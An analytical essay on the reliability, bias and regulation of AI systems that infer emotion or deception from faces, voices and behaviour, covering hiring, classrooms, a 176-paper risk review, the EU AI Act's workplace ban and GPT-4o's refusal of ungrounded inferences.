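One predicted harm in hiring is that biased analysis of faces or speech in video interviews could perpetuate and spread discrimination. A model biased against long pauses affects everyone who applies to any company that uses it, not just one recruiter's applicants. Tests have documented uneven accuracy. GPT-4o did better on a test of reading eyes when the faces were White, and DecepGPT lost about five points when it judged people from a country it hadn't trained on. Neither result shows that anybody missed out on a job. But applicants who never see their scores can't report a wrong one, so a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that the harm is rare.

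Liu and colleagues warn that in education, a warm robot or avatar may gain credibility it hasn't earned. Classroom monitoring could cause harm in a different way. Platt and colleagues' system labelled students as distracted for looking left. Over a term, a student who takes notes on a second screen could collect dozens of "distracted" entries. A lecturer might remember these when writing a reference, and so judge the student's character from repeated errors about momentary attention. Nobody has reported this happening with the system, and the risk is much lower if a lecturer uses only the whole-class summary, for instance to decide when to take a break.

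### Whether people would do better

A defender of these systems could reply that people often read too much into each other's behaviour. Recruiters form impressions from a handshake, and people correctly tell lies from truths only about 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Police officers are not significantly better than anyone else. Loconte and colleagues cite a study of interview transcripts in which a trained algorithm was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 54.7% for lay people and 59.4% for experts. An algorithm is also easier to examine, because a company can run it on thousands of old cases and measure its bias, which it can hardly do with a recruiter.

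This is a serious argument, and it rules out comparing a model with a perfect judge. But the algorithm that scored 77.3% was trained for that kind of interview, and such algorithms often do worse on other kinds. People's accuracy can also rise to about 70% when they use evidence-based methods, such as carefully choosing when to reveal what they know in an interview.

Accuracy alone can't settle the question either, because the two kinds of error have different costs. Take the insurer's 1,000 claimants again, and suppose that a trusting human examiner accuses 30% of the liars and 10% of the honest people:

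| | Liars caught | Liars missed | Honest people accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 15 | 35 | 95 |
| Detector | 35 | 15 | 285 |

On a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, the detector would score higher, 70% to 60%. In use, it catches 20 more liars but also flags 190 more honest people as liars. It is the better choice only if missing a liar is at least 9.5 times as bad as accusing an honest person.

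A fair comparison would give the same real cases to people alone, to the model alone and to people using the model. The cases would need a realistic share of lies and an independent way to establish the truth, such as documents that surface later. The researchers would report missed lies separately from truthful people judged to be lying, and give both figures for different groups of people. They should also test an approach that ignores demeanour. Markowitz and Levine describe evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception, so the most relevant alternative to the model may be an examiner who checks the facts, for example by phoning the repair garage.

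### Offering several readings

Liu and colleagues suggest that systems stop giving a single verdict. When a student is silent, the software could say that the "student may be thinking, or hesitant" rather than report low engagement, and the teacher would work out which explanation is right. They hope this would make the system less of a judge and more of a partner.

One advantage of listing possibilities is that it makes clear that a short clip often isn't enough to tell what someone feels or intends. The list may also prompt the teacher to do something useful, such as ask the student. The equivalent for the lie detector would be a message that about one in nine people with this result is lying, which is much harder to read too much into than "deceptive".

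But the choice of readings matters. "Thinking, or hesitant" leaves out the possibility that the student has stopped caring, so a teacher who trusts the list could be misled into too kind a view of the student. A list that covered every possibility would almost never be wrong, but it would be almost useless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that systems that generate many possibilities could overwhelm or mislead users.

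Probabilities would make the readings testable. Suppose the system gives "thinking" 60%, "hesitant" 30% and "something else" 10%, and the researchers then ask the student. They could score each answer as

score = ln(probability given to the reading that the student reports)

If the student was hesitant, the score is ln 0.3, or about −1.20. A system that had put 90% on "thinking" and 5% on "hesitant" would score about −3.00. Scores closer to 0 are better, so over many silences this rewards systems whose confidence is justified. A system that gives the same percentages every time would score worse than one that can tell the silences apart.

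Even accurate probabilities might not change what teachers do, because a busy teacher may read the first interpretation on the list and ignore the rest. An experiment could give some teachers a single label, some a list of interpretations with probabilities, and some only the cue, such as "silent for six seconds, looking at the page", and then compare how often each group's responses helped the student. If the teachers with only the cue did just as well as the others, the system wouldn't need to interpret the silence.

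## Which risks the papers address and what laws and developers restrict

Liu and colleagues also examined how the 176 papers in their review deal with ethical risks. They found that 79 mention none, 22 mention a risk without acting on it, and 75 put at least one safeguard in place. The review includes both studies of patients and studies of cooking videos, where failing to discuss ethics matters less.

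Most of the safeguards protect people's data, but few deal with the possibility that a system is wrong about someone.

### Addressed and remaining risks

Liu and colleagues counted a risk as addressed if a paper acknowledged it and described a concrete control, such as blurring faces. They counted it as remaining if the paper raised it as unresolved, emerging or outside the study's scope.

| Risk | Addressed mentions | Remaining mentions | Share addressed |
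|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 76 | 28 | 73% |
| Hate and toxicity | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Operational misuse, such as unsafe autonomous action | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Security | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Discrimination and bias | 14 | 48 | 23% |
| Deception | 4 | 17 | 19% |

Privacy makes up more than half of the 142 mentions of addressed risks. Discrimination is the most common remaining risk. Of the 17 remaining mentions of deception, 13 concern misinformation.

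These figures count mentions, not papers, and one concern may count twice. The coding scheme categorises privacy risks both by what someone does with data and by the type of data, so a single warning about leaked health records could add two mentions. Counting only the actions gives 46 addressed and 19 remaining mentions for privacy, and 8 addressed and 26 remaining for discrimination, so the contrast between the two holds. A risk counts as addressed if there is a control for it, even if no one has shown that the control works.

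### Private but wrong

Masking a face is a known procedure, and a developer can check the software's output to see whether the face is still recognisable. The other common privacy safeguards are similarly concrete: processing data on the device, switching off data retention, and getting consent.

No comparable procedure makes an inference sound. That requires evidence of validity, which most of the papers lack. Liu and colleagues list many of the measures that would help, such as bias audits, tests on other populations and confidence scores, among proposals that nobody had yet put into practice. In some papers a therapist or teacher supervised the system, which helps only if that person notices the errors.

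Researchers can test for discrimination by comparing a model's accuracy between groups, but the comparison is only as good as the labels. Suppose observers mistake 10% of calm faces in one group for angry ones, and 20% in another. A model that copied the observers' labels perfectly would score 100% for both groups, yet it would wrongly label calm people in the second group as angry twice as often. To discover this, researchers would need independent evidence of what people felt. They would also need to know each person's group, which creates a separate privacy problem.

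A privacy safeguard can make wrong inferences harder to find. Platt and colleagues' classroom system deletes its video, so nobody can check afterwards whether a student it labelled "distracted" was looking at a second screen. Deleting the video is still sensible, but the developers could first check the system's conclusions on a sample of recordings kept with students' consent. Consent doesn't solve the problem either, because a student who agrees to be recorded hasn't agreed that the resulting description is true.

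Liu and colleagues recommend that every study that discusses ethics include at least one concrete safeguard. Blurring faces alone would meet that standard. They also recommend measuring a system's risks in the same study as its performance, which would do more to expose wrong inferences.

### A list of 314 risks

Liu and colleagues sorted the risks using AIR 2024, a scheme with 314 categories. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, compiled it from eight government and 16 company policies.

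None of the 314 categories specifically covers unsupported inferences. "Unauthorized inference" comes under privacy and concerns permission. "Profiling" comes under automated decision-making, alongside decisions about jobs, housing and insurance, and "Classification of individuals" comes under discrimination. Even if a developer got consent, left every decision to a person and treated all groups alike, the system could still give a therapist a result that labels a desperate patient as calm.

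Zeng and colleagues note that rules in the EU, the US and China all address the possibility of erroneous decisions, but classify this under automated decision-making. Liu and colleagues found only two mentions of that category, both unresolved.

The omission probably arose because Zeng and colleagues built the scheme only from risks that the policies named. The company policies mainly listed things that customers must not do with a model. Such a list is unlikely to include wrong answers, which are defects in the product rather than misuse by a customer. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Baidu, did mention accuracy in their disclaimers, but only to make users responsible for it.

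The review therefore can't show how many papers discuss wrong inferences. If a paper warned that a model may misread patients, a coder could have filed the warning under misinformation, medical advice or discrimination, or left it out because no category fitted.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban, in Article 5(1)(f), also covers selling systems for this purpose and has applied since February 2025.

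The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban. The final Act explains it in recital 44, one of the introductory passages that set out the law's reasons. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes that the recital refers to the "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability" of technology that claims to infer states of mind. These are close to the three conditions that Barrett and colleagues tested in their review of facial expressions. The recital also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education.

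Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. Zeng and colleagues found 23 types of risk in the EU's rules when they included recitals, but only seven were subject to binding requirements in the AI Act. The Act's recitals include scientific doubts about inferring emotions in general, but the Act bans the practice only in certain places.

HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) apply the ban only to inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice patterns and the way someone types. Under this interpretation, the ban prohibits an employer from inferring that a worker is angry from how she types, but not from what she writes. According to HRD, the guidelines also apply the ban to recruitment and probation.

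The ban doesn't mention biometric data; that limit comes from the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes the guidelines as non-binding, so a court could interpret the ban more broadly.

Under recital 18 of the Act, detecting an obvious smile, frown or raised voice counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses it to infer an emotion. Physical states such as pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so the definition excludes systems that detect tired drivers.

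Some of the systems described earlier would be hard to classify. Software that labels a job applicant "anxious" from her face would fall under the ban, but the label "evasive" describes how she answered and isn't clearly an emotion. A system that scores students' engagement could well fall under the ban, although the recital's examples of emotions include satisfaction and amusement but not attention.

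The medical and safety exceptions depend on a system's purpose, not its accuracy. Software that infers distress for medical reasons may be as unreliable as software that infers it for a manager.

### Emotion recognition outside work and education

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act does not prohibit all emotion recognition. A shop may still use it on customers, for example. The Act classes such systems as high-risk, so their developers and users must meet extra requirements.

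Those requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

The amendment left the ban in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, says the amendment cancelled nothing already in force and added two prohibitions. Neither concerns emotion recognition. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says national authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but in practice enforcement has to wait until each country has set up its authority.

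In late 2026, a European employer can't legally use AI to infer employees' feelings from their voices. A shop can use it on customers, and doesn't yet have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

### What OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse

Developers can also train a model to refuse certain questions about people. An early example for voice is in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a document that describes the model's risks and safety tests. OpenAI distinguished two kinds of inference about a speaker:

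| | Ungrounded inference | Sensitive trait attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The sound alone could not settle it | The sound alone could plausibly settle it |
| Examples | Intelligence, personality, religion, occupation, criminal history | Accent, nationality |
| What OpenAI trained GPT-4o to do | Refuse | Answer cautiously, for example that someone sounds British |

In OpenAI's tests of ungrounded inference, the share of correct responses rose from 60% in an early version of the model to 84% in the released one. That figure combines refusals and cautious answers, so it doesn't show how often the model still judged a speaker's intelligence. For another risk, identifying people by their voices, OpenAI reported correct refusals (98%) and correct compliance (83%) separately. Separate figures would have been more useful for ungrounded inference too, because guessing that someone is unintelligent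 is usually worse than refusing to name an accent.

Neither list of examples includes emotion, although OpenAI's outside testers had examined risks from "emotional perception". Under OpenAI's definition, whether an inference about emotion is grounded may depend on the exact claim. In El-Tawil and colleagues' tests, a speech model's ratings of excitement matched observers' ratings better than they matched the speakers' own, so "the speaker sounds excited" may be a grounded inference even if "the speaker is excited" is not.

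Refusing to infer emotion altogether would also conflict with products that rely on such inferences, such as Google's Affective Dialog. Such a feature can be useful even when it misjudges the user's feelings. Speaking more gently to someone who sounds upset rarely does harm, but a written report that the person was upset needs better evidence.

Developers also restrict customers through usage policies. Zeng and colleagues found that these policies often went further than government rules in 2024, but none of the 16 they examined covered harm to workers' rights and working conditions. That category includes undue surveillance, which a US executive order had named as a concern in 2023.

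### Restricting places or requiring evidence

The European ban depends mainly on where a system operates and what data it uses. OpenAI's definition of ungrounded inference instead depends on whether the data can support the conclusion. A law could take the second approach and require developers to provide evidence for every inference they claim their system can make. The two approaches would treat the same systems differently:

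| System | European ban | A rule requiring evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Infers employees' anger from their voices | Illegal | Legal if the answers match how angry employees really are |
| Infers employees' anger from the wording of their emails | Outside the ban | The same evidence, for text |
| Infers shoppers' moods from their faces | Outside the ban | The same evidence, for shoppers |
| Infers patients' distress for medical reasons | Exempt, even in a workplace | The same evidence, for patients |
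| Counts smiles at a till | Outside the ban if nobody infers an emotion from them | Evidence that it counts smiles correctly |

A rule requiring evidence would close the gap for text and apply to the medical and safety uses that the ban exempts. It would also encourage more modest claims. A company that had tested its software only against observers' labels could advertise that it detects when callers sound annoyed to other people, but not that it detects when callers are annoyed.

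A ban on labelling employees' emotions is much easier to enforce than a rule requiring evidence that the labels are valid. An inspector doesn't need to judge a validity study to establish that a company is doing this. If evidence were required, companies would have a strong incentive to submit whatever looked best, such as 80% agreement with annotators on clear-cut clips, and regulators would need the expertise to recognise what that figure doesn't measure.

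The ban also protects people from correct inferences. An employee may not want her manager to know that she resents him, and a more accurate system would be more likely to reveal it. The imbalance of power is therefore a stronger reason for the ban than unreliability. Unreliability alone would also justify restrictions in shops, and it could disappear as the technology improves.

For some inferences, a strict evidence rule might at first work almost like a ban. Few collections of speech include speakers' own ratings of how excited or positive they felt, so few companies could support a claim to detect those states from a voice until they collected more data.

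The high-risk requirements could combine the two approaches. They oblige developers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. The technical standards explaining how to comply are not yet available, and Data Protection Report notes that the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish them. The requirements' effect on emotion recognition will depend largely on what the standards accept as a correct answer. If agreement with observers is enough, a developer could comply without asking anyone how they felt.
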